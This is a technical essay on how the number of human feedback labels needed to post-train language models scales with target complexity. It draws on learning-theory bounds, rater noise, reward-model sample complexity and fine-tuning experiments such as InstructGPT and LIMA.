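# How the Amount of Human Feedback Needed Grows with the Complexity of What Is Being Taught

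## What feedback, labels and target complexity mean

Developers train large language models using judgements of the models' replies. A rater picks the better of two replies, scores a reply out of five, or checks one against a correct answer, and training then shifts the model toward replies that would be judged better. A label is a single judgement used in training. The target is the behaviour or standard of judgement that the developer wants to teach through the labels.

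A friendly tone seems like a small thing to teach a model, factual accuracy a larger one, and fine moral judgement larger still. If the number of labels needed rises in the same order, the more complex targets will cost more to teach, because human labels are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. The number of labels needed also affects what feedback can teach at all. If a model has already learned a concept of good moral judgement from its training text, a modest number of labels might be enough to get it to use that concept. If it hasn't, it has to learn the whole concept from the labels, and nobody may be able to afford enough of them.

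### From predicting text to learning from judgements

Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A model fresh from this stage, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives an example in which two models both produce the right name but differ in how they answer. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

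Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used their judgements in three ways during training.

- **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts. The training objective was still next-token prediction, now on good answers instead of web pages.
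- **Comparisons.** The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A comparison records which of two answers the rater judged better. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score, so that its scores would predict the contractors' choices.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labelled anything at this stage. A penalty for drifting away from the demonstration-trained model limited how far the training could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

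Comparisons are popular partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. But Lambert points out that the chosen answer may still be wrong, even though it is better than the alternative.

Many labels now come from machines. For a maths problem, a program can label the answer that matches the known solution as preferred. For a request such as a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, developers can generate one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without, and treat the first as preferred. Other developers have a language model rate the responses. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Where a program can check the answer, a newer kind of post-training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards drops the reward model and rewards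 the model being trained directly for getting the answer right.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which assumes that each answer has an underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

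Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability because, as Lambert notes, only the difference enters the formula. The trainer fits the reward model by minimising the average of −log P over the raters' actual choices. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and one who picks B adds 1.31, so surprising choices move the scores most.

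A single score per answer cannot represent groups of raters who disagree. If half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is zero, the same as if every rater had chosen at random between two equally good answers.

### Four senses of a complex target

People who call a target complex may have any of four properties in mind, and the four come apart.

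A target can take a lot of information to describe from scratch. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. Its running example is grade-school maths. A self-contained program that solves 90% of such problems would presumably be very long, since it has to parse English, plan the steps and do the sums.

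The same target can have a short description for a particular model. A program with access to a language model's weights can use the English and arithmetic the model has already learned, so it may need little more than instructions for applying them. The length of the shortest such program that performs a task is the task's conditional complexity. It depends on both the task and the model, so a target may have a short description for one model and a long one for a weaker model.

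Some targets are hard for people to agree on. Researchers usually measure this by rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement were exactly one half, 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. Raters marking grade-school maths answers would have a kappa close to 1, even if the program needed to solve the problems were long.

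A target can also be hard to carry out even when its requirements are clear. The rule for multiplying two fifty-digit numbers fits in a few lines, but a model working without tools has many chances to make a mistake. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes some behaviours as being behind barriers, meaning that the model can reach them only through a series of individually unlikely steps, through long-term planning, or through tool use.

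A cheerful tone is a long target to specify from scratch, because a program that writes cheerfully on any subject must first be able to write. For a current chat model it is very short. The instruction "Answer cheerfully" has 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits each, and is enough to produce most of the intended tone. The tone is also easy to carry out. How much raters agree depends on exactly what they judge. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one that tells them to stop overthinking it and one that acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Few people would dispute which reply is warmer, but they might well disagree about which they would rather receive, which is a different target.

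The rule against stating falsehoods takes only a few words to write. A program written from scratch to follow it while still answering questions would have to contain the facts, so it is probably the longest of the three examples. Given a model, the length depends on which facts the weights already hold. Labels need only favour answers that use those facts, but missing facts have to come from outside the model. Raters can agree closely if they have the time and sources to check answers, and less closely if they judge by plausibility. The main difficulty is in execution, since a model may represent the rule well and still break it by misrecalling a date.

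The rule's scope is also somewhat uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is whether an output matches the model's own "belief", from truthfulness, which is whether the output is true of the world. They could not observe the model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness. A rater's comparison of two answers guarantees neither, because both answers may be false and the rater may have picked the less wrong one.

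A model might be taught to weigh a moral dilemma, such as whether a nurse should keep a dying patient's secret from his daughter. Explaining from scratch how to do this well would take a long description, but it is far from clear how long a description a trained model would need. Pretraining text contains a great deal of moral argument but also many incompatible standards, so the labels must single out one of them, perhaps using rare cases where they diverge. This target looks worst on rater agreement. Two careful raters can understand the case equally well and choose differently, and more labels will measure their split more precisely without removing it, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.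 When carrying out the task, current models write fluent paragraphs that weigh considerations, but it is harder for them to give the same consideration the same weight when the details of the case change.

### Teaching and selection

Post-training feedback can be seen as teaching, which builds a concept or skill that the model lacked, or as selection (many authors call it elicitation), which makes the model use one it already had. If feedback teaches, the labels have to supply the missing content, so the number needed should grow with how much is missing. If it selects, the number should depend on how many rival behaviours the labels have to tell apart, and a target that would be very complex to learn from scratch may still need few labels.

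Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave the selection reading its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis, and tested it by training a model on 1,000 demonstrations. The hypothesis holds that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", leaving alignment to teach the model which formats to use with its users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

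The hypothesis combines several claims. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separates the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining from the claim that post-training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities. It objects that the LIMA experiments mostly tested chat style, where superficial changes can make a large difference. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial knowledge makes up a significant portion of alignment, especially for safety and detoxification, but not all of it. Part of the dispute is about definitions. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters could point to how few examples a model needs and critics to how long its scores keep rising, without contradicting each other.

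Lambert favours elicitation as an intuition but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning on some maths problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a broad set of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of format. He expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for lighter post-training, as developers of the strongest models spend more computing power on this stage. Anthropic's *persona selection model* extends the selection reading to character. In this account, pretraining equips a language model to simulate many human-like personas, and post-training adjusts how one of them, the Assistant, responds.

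Li and Liu propose separating elicitation from creation, their term for what amounts to teaching, according to what the base model could practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creation if it brings new ones within that budget. Much instruction following, formatting and style can fall under elicitation. The training method alone does not determine which of the two occurs, since demonstrations from a stronger model can add new behaviours, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the base model mostly changes how often existing ones appear.

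Reweighting can still look dramatic. In the idealised case that Li and Liu analyse, the trained model's odds of producing answer A over answer B equal the base model's odds multiplied by exp((R_A − R_B)/β), where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model produces A a thousand times less often than B, a reward advantage of 6.9β makes the two equally common, and an advantage of 13.8β makes A a thousand times more common. Anyone who saw only the typical answers before and after training would probably call this a new skill. But an answer that has zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever the reward.

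It is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether training selected an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. For example, two models may score zero on a set of algebra problems, one because it lacks the algebra and the other because it was never shown the required answer format, and both may improve with training. The number of examples needed does not cleanly separate the cases either. By Donoway and colleagues' analysis, a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a small count is weak evidence for selection on its own.

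### What a label count depends on

A figure such as "30,000 labels" has no fixed meaning unless the method, model, test and target score are stated. The useful quantity is labels to target, the number of labels at which that method, applied to that model, first reaches that score on that test.

The number of labels in a dataset depends on whether one counts prompts or comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so their 33,000 prompts correspond to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Either number could be defended as the label count, and the two differ by at least a factor of six. The comparisons are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they got better results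 by processing each prompt's comparisons together.

The test matters because a model can easily meet some targets in ways that nobody wanted. A model that declines every question states no falsehoods, so researchers who use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common errors, also score whether answers are informative. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the models trained with reinforcement learning leaned toward answers that were truthful but uninformative. The number of labels needed to make a model truthful would therefore look lower if the test scored truthfulness alone than if it also required informative answers.

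Target complexity also depends on the required score, since getting from 90% to 100% may take far more information than getting to 90%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose that score, so they study the whole trade-off between program length and score.

The number of labels needed can also depend on their source. A program that checks sums gives the same result every time, but paid raters disagree with one another on perhaps a quarter of comparisons, so a method that needs few labels from the program may need many more from the raters. Machine labels can sometimes replace human ones. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time on which chat answer was better, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. They measured this on 50 pairs of answers to general requests, which is weak evidence that a model's labels could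 replace people's on a question like the nurse's.

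## What learning theory says about the number of labels

Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs to pick the right rule from a set of candidates. In the simplest case, the target is a rule, called a concept, that sorts a model's answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and each label gives the correct verdict on one answer. Theorists can prove that any method needs at least a certain number of labels, and that a larger number is enough for a sensible method.

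### The one-bit limit

Suppose there are 2^20 candidate concepts, just over a million, each equally likely to be correct, and the rater never makes a mistake. Each label eliminates the candidates that disagree with it. The best question splits the remaining candidates evenly, so either answer eliminates half of them. With such questions, the first label leaves 524,288 candidates, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one. No choice of questions can do this in fewer than 20 labels, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information and identifying one of 2^20 equally likely candidates takes 20 bits.

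Most real questions yield much less than one bit of information. If an answer is acceptable under 99% of the remaining candidates, the rater will almost certainly accept it, so the verdict provides only about 0.08 bits on average.

The limit applies only to choices between two options. A score from one to five can carry up to 2.3 bits, a correct six-digit answer almost 20, and a demonstration several paragraphs long perhaps hundreds. The thousand demonstrations in the LIMA experiment may therefore have carried far more information than a thousand comparisons would have.

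A ranking carries less information than the number of comparisons it yields would suggest. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. A dataset like the one behind InstructGPT records that ranking as 36 comparisons, but many of them follow from the others. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking K answers takes on the order of K log K comparisons if someone chooses them well, and K² log K if the pairs are drawn at random. For nine answers, no method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 19 comparisons. Random draws would take about 150 comparisons on average to cover all 36 pairs, and about 98 to cover the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, whose order can't be inferred from other comparisons.

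### How many random labels are enough

Developers can rarely ask ideal questions, so they usually pay raters to label a batch of prompts and answers. The standard result for this case is the Occam bound. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, traces it to 1987 work by Blumer and colleagues. The bound assumes that the examples are independent random draws and that at least one candidate rule fits every label. Let ε be the highest error rate the developer will accept, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

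1. Take a bad candidate, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It matches a single random label with probability below 1 − ε, and all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. With a million candidates, some bad one may match every label by luck. To control this, give each candidate h a weight P(h) before seeing any labels, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Then require that each bad candidate has at most a δP(h) chance of matching by luck, which keeps the total chance of being fooled at or below δ.
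3. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δP(h) and solving for m gives

m = (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / ε

If the learner always picks the heaviest candidate that fits all the labels, its choice weighs at least as much as the right concept, so we can use the right concept's weight in the formula.

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, so ε and δ are both 0.05. With a prior of 2^−20 on the right concept, ln 1/P(h) is 13.9 and ln 1/δ is 3.0, and the bound is about 337 labels. With a prior of 1/8, it is about 102. In both cases, about 60 of the labels don't depend on the prior and would be needed even to check a single candidate. Each halving of the prior adds about 14 labels.

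The gap between 20 ideal questions and 337 random ones arises because random examples seldom separate the right concept from a close rival. A concept that is wrong on 6% of cases still matches the rater's labels on the other 94%. For the same reason, cutting the allowed error ε from 5% to 1% multiplies both figures by five, to about 1,690 and 510. Moral standards that agree on ordinary cases and differ on rare ones would take many random labels to tell apart, even if each standard were familiar. If two standards differ on 1% of prompts, a developer needs about 300 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one on which they differ.

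The bound gives a number of labels that is sufficient, though fewer may be enough. Langford proves that it is "sometimes tight", meaning that for some learning problems nobody can improve on it much without extra information. Other problems need far fewer labels. For example, if all the candidates are the same rule under different names, the learner needs only the fixed part of that number.

### Pretraining as a prior

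The learner has to decide how much weight to give each concept before it sees the labels. Pretraining also happens before anyone collects labels, so a pretrained model can be seen as a prior over concepts. It can learn some ways of judging answers with a little training, while others are harder for it to learn.

Langford's tutorial also connects the prior to description length. If a code is fixed in advance and no codeword is the beginning of another, the code defines a prior that gives a concept with an L-bit description a weight of 2^−L. The code may draw on a pretrained model, in which case L is the concept's conditional complexity, the length of its description given that model. A concept that takes 20 bits to describe from scratch might take three bits given the model, which would raise its weight from 2^−20 to 2^−3 and cut the bound from 337 labels to 102.

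The bound depends heavily on the code used to write the instruction. At eight bits per character, "Answer cheerfully" is 136 bits long, and the bound for recognising cheerful answers is about 1,950 labels. A code that needed only two bits per character of ordinary English would lower the bound to about 530. Neither figure predicts how many labels a real model would need, because nobody can determine a network's prior from its weights, although researchers have begun to measure the lengths of the programs needed to adapt particular models. Fine-tuning also adjusts millions of parameters a little at a time, whereas the bound assumes a learner that chooses the concept with the most prior weight among those that fit the labels.

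McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee holds even when the prior is badly wrong, so domain knowledge can go into the prior without proof that it is correct. But a poor prior increases the number of labels required. If pretraining had left the right concept with a weight of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, the bound would rise from 337 labels to 614. In the analysis by Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, the whole learning curve, not just its end point, likewise depends on the prior over concepts.

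The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of one over the concept's prior probability, so a concept that is a million times less likely than another needs about 280 more labels. The theory therefore has no sharp line between selecting a concept and teaching one, except when the prior probability is zero. The bound is then infinite, as with the zero-probability answers in Li and Liu's analysis.

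### What noisy raters cost

Human raters make mistakes and disagree, so their labels carry less than one bit each. If a rater gives the wrong verdict at random with probability q, information theory puts the most that one label can carry at 1 − H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

When 20% of labels are wrong, the binary entropy H is about 0.72, so each label provides at most 0.28 bits. Learning a 20-bit concept then takes at least 72 labels, even if every question is ideal. At a 40% error rate, each label provides at most 0.029 bits, and the minimum rises to about 690 labels.

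| Rater's error rate | Bits per label | Minimum labels, 3-bit concept | Minimum labels, 20-bit concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 6 | 38 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 11 | 72 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 26 | 169 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 104 | 689 |

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and each contractor missed it independently at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%, and each comparison would provide at most 0.36 bits of information. This is only an illustration, because real errors are concentrated in close comparisons.

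Disagreement among raters can therefore be mistaken for complexity. In the table, a 3-bit concept labelled by raters who err 40% of the time needs more labels than a 20-bit concept labelled by raters who err 20% of the time. A researcher who saw the 689 labels in the bottom row and assumed 20% error would infer a concept of about 190 bits, nearly ten times the true size. Moral judgements probably combine a complex target with low agreement, and to separate the two, researchers need several raters to label the same items, not just a label count.

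Some apparent noise comes from raters who apply a different standard. Suppose 60% of raters follow one moral rule on contested cases and 40% follow its opposite, all with perfect consistency. If a developer pools the labels, every contested case appears to have a 40% error rate, and learning the majority's 20-bit rule takes about 690 labels. If the developer knew which group each rater belonged to, they could in principle learn both rules from 20 ideal labels each.

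Noise also weakens the guarantee for random samples, since no candidate will fit all the labels. McAllester's form of the bound for this case limits the gap between a concept's true error rate and its error rate on the labelled sample to the square root of (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2m). Keeping that gap under five percentage points takes about 3,370 labels for the 2^−20 prior and about 1,020 for the 1/8 prior, both ten times as many as in the noiseless case.

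### Learning a score for every answer

A reward model must give every answer a score, which is harder than sorting answers into two groups. The number of comparisons needed to train it depends heavily on whether learning about one answer reveals anything about others.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) considers the case where labels for one prompt reveal nothing about any other. To rank every possible answer to every prompt exactly, a developer must then in effect sort a separate list for each prompt. This takes around |S||A| log |A| comparisons, where |S| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible answers. For 1,000 prompts with nine answers each, the minimum is about 19,000 comparisons, and the developer would learn nothing from them about the 1,001st prompt. If the possible answers include every string of text a model could write, the number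 of comparisons is too large to collect. Badrinath and colleagues use the result to argue for numerical rewards over comparisons, but scoring each answer separately would still take |S||A| labels, which is fewer only by a factor of log |A|.

A reward model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a reward that is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and answer. In a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and the comparisons are used only to learn the d weights. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the error after n comparisons is roughly proportional to the square root of d/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features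 takes twice as many for the same error. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so for the hardest problems of this kind no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor.

Pretraining matters here because it supplies the features. If they already include something like "acknowledges the person's distress", a comparison between a warm reply and a cold one adjusts the weight on that feature, which changes the scores of replies on every other subject too. This analysis holds the features fixed, so if no combination of them tracks the target, comparisons cannot create one that does. Zhu and colleagues note that the InstructGPT team let the features change along with their weights during reward training, which the formula does not cover.

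The formula also measures error only along the directions that the comparisons explored, so a feature stays unlearned if the compared answers never differed on it. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible answers in which a learner that picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A learner that lowers the scores of rarely compared answers does well on the same example. The constant in front of the square root grows steeply with the range of the rewards, because when one answer is so much better than another that every rater picks it, the comparison shows little about how much better it is.

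In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study which sets of candidate rewards are learnable. In their setting, each answer is either good or bad, labels mark the good answers in a batch, and the learner must pick a good answer from a new batch. They define the alignment dimension of a set of rewards as the largest number of answer pairs such that, whichever answer is chosen as the winner in each pair, some reward in the set matches those choices. A set is learnable from a finite number of labels exactly when this dimension is finite. If prompts are unlimited and each may have its own unrelated reward, the dimension is infinite and no finite number of labels is enough. For a finite set of candidate rewards, Hanneke and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Joshi and colleagues, in which the learner's shortfall is roughly proportional to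 the logarithm of the number of candidates and inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The same logarithm appears in the Occam bound when all candidates have equal weight.

### Which comparisons the raters see

A reward model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the difference to two quantities. The first is the margin, which is the gap between the true scores of two answers. When the margin is large, a reward model with moderate errors still orders the answers correctly. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the data determine the differences between answers that will matter at test time. If raters compare only jokes with jokes and recipes with recipes, even a million comparisons may not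 determine how a joke ranks against a recipe.

Their guarantee has the form

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D × C / (k² × connectivity)

Here D is a constant and k can take whatever value makes the guarantee strongest. C measures how flexible the reward model is. It shrinks as labels accumulate, and for many common models it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. For those models, halving the connectivity multiplies the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by four, and halving the margin multiplies it by 16. The number needed in practice may well rise more slowly, since the guarantee covers the worst case.

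Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data, with 16 items and comparisons generated by a small neural network. They spread the items' scores out evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest margins. This made the scores much easier to learn from few comparisons, but the advantage faded as the number of comparisons grew. When they changed which answers appeared as the rejected ones, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

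They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The comparisons came from crowd workers in HH-RLHF, people and AI together in PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit votes in SHP, and GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. For the test, a separate reward model relabelled a set of UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
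|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the number of labels held constant, accuracy ranged over eight percentage points. SHP gave higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in many ways besides these two quantities. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of comparisons it contains.

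Developers can affect both quantities by changing how they generate answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies the common practice of sampling N answers, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the rest. A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen answers cluster at the top of the range and middling answers are seldom compared with each other. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main cost. Part of the benefit of a large N may come from how labels are counted, since picking the best of eight answers can convey three bits but the dataset records it as one comparison.

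### What low and high counts imply

A low label count is informative because m yes-or-no labels can form only 2^m patterns. If the starting model, training method, prompts and any random choices in training are fixed, the process can produce at most 2^m different results. If 20 labels are enough to reach a target, then at most about a million results were possible, and one of them met the target. Something that fits the labels must therefore already have had a short description, or equivalently a high prior weight, given the model and the method. Learning theorists have a more general version of this argument. Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that, for a broad range of concept classes, whatever is learnable is learnable by a method that finds short descriptions. Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts this result in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* and removes a technical limitation from it.

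The argument shows only that some concept that fits the labels had high prior weight. That concept may not be the intended one. For example, it may be a preference for longer answers that happens to match every choice the raters made. The high prior weight also comes from the model, the method and the prompts together. To attribute it to pretraining, researchers would have to change the pretraining data and then apply the same labels. The argument applies only to yes-or-no labels, not to demonstrations, which can carry far more bits each.

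A high label count is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but the raters disagree, the compared answers are too similar, or the comparisons miss the cases in the test. The training method may also be inefficient, since the Occam bound does not guarantee that a real method will do as well as the bound allows. If raters err 40% of the time, even a 3-bit concept that the model almost has already needs at least 104 labels, whereas ideal questions and perfect raters could convey an unfamiliar 20-bit concept with 20 labels.

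Even a score that stops improving is weak evidence that the concept is absent. In another synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues generated preferences that no single score per answer could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the reward model's predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences did fit a single score. The extra error came from the form of the reward model, and a different form might have learned the same preferences from the same labels.

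## Fine-tuning experiments on style, skills and new facts

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. To find out how many examples a style, skill or fact requires, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on increasing numbers of demonstrations, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and see where the test score stops rising. If the score levels off after 100, the model had probably learned most of the target during pretraining. If it keeps rising, fine-tuning could be either teaching the model something new or selecting something it had already learned.

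A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison, so the number of demonstrations needed to teach something is a poor guide to the number of comparisons needed. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on a thousand answers totalling about 685,000 tokens. If each token supplied a tenth of a bit that the model could not already predict, the set would carry almost 70,000 bits. A thousand comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits. Much of the information in the demonstrations would concern the subjects of the answers rather than how an assistant should write, but the gap is still very large.

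### LIMA and its critics

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA in 2023 by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent tone, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, each time choosing the better of two answers or marking neither as significantly better. LIMA did at least as well as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, on 65% of prompts, and at least as well as GPT-4 on 43%. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many demonstrations.

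Two smaller experiments test more directly how much data a model needs to learn a chat style. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing sets of Stack Exchange answers, and a sixteenfold increase in data did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Filtering the same source for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. In the second experiment, LIMA was first trained without any dialogues, and 15 of its 42 replies in ten test conversations failed. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training set, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test was small, but 30 dialogues seem too few to have taught a model to converse from scratch.

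In a forum post, *MetaAI*, an early critic complained that the team had run no standard benchmark tests and had counted ties in LIMA's favour. Crowd workers preferred LIMA to GPT-4 on 18% of prompts and GPT-4 to LIMA on 57%. The critic estimated that without ties LIMA would win 29% of the time against GPT-4 and 54% against DaVinci003. The critic also noticed that the team gave its 30 safety prompts only to LIMA. LIMA answered 80% of them safely after training on just 13 examples of refusing harmful requests, but that result is hard to judge without figures for the other models. One commenter thought the critique overstated, since benchmark questions can leak into training data and GPT-4 was the strongest rival available.

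In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that human ratings can miss weaknesses in a model's knowledge and coding. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT rather than by people. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding stayed flat or fell as the researchers added data. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was wrong throughout.

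Demonstrations that matched the test worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues used about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling those in one factual benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose much closer to ChatGPT's. The general data had therefore worked less well partly because few of its demonstrations used the skills being tested.

### Format levels off before reasoning

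In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and evaluated them on tests with checkable answers. They used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, or until a dataset ran out. The tasks were grade-school maths (GSM8K, up to 7,500 demonstrations), multi-step questions (2,700), coding (10,000) and following detailed instructions, for which they tried two datasets, Conifer (5,000) and Dolly (15,000). People wrote the maths solutions and Dolly answers, and language models wrote the coding and Conifer answers. The researchers assembled the multi-step answers from sub-questions that people had checked.

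Scores closely followed a power law,

score = a × D^(1/b)

where D is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve passes 50% at about 1,400 demonstrations and 60% at about 5,500, and would pass 70% at about 18,000, which is more than the dataset holds. Each further ten points thus costs three or four times as many demonstrations. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because it would put the score above 100% before D reached 300,000.

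A larger b means a flatter curve. The fitted values imply the following relative rise in score each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

| Target | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 9.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Multi-step questions | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Coding | 3.0% | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

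Maths gains most from extra data in all three models, but the other results do not divide neatly into skills and styles. Coding gains less than either kind of instruction following on Llama 3 and Mistral, but more than both on Llama 2. This is probably because Llama 3 and Mistral had learned more coding in pretraining. With a single demonstration, the fitted curves put Llama 3 at 27% on the coding test, Mistral at 17% and Llama 2 at 4%. The choice of dataset also affects the results. On Llama 3, instruction following looks nearly twice as responsive to data with Conifer as with Dolly, because Conifer's prompts resemble those in the test and Dolly's do not.

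To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, the team had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B and 70B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and all of the demonstrations. Each demonstration used a series of small questions and answers to reach a final answer in a fixed layout. Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 demonstrations, while reasoning and arithmetic errors, and the total number of mistakes, kept falling as the data grew.

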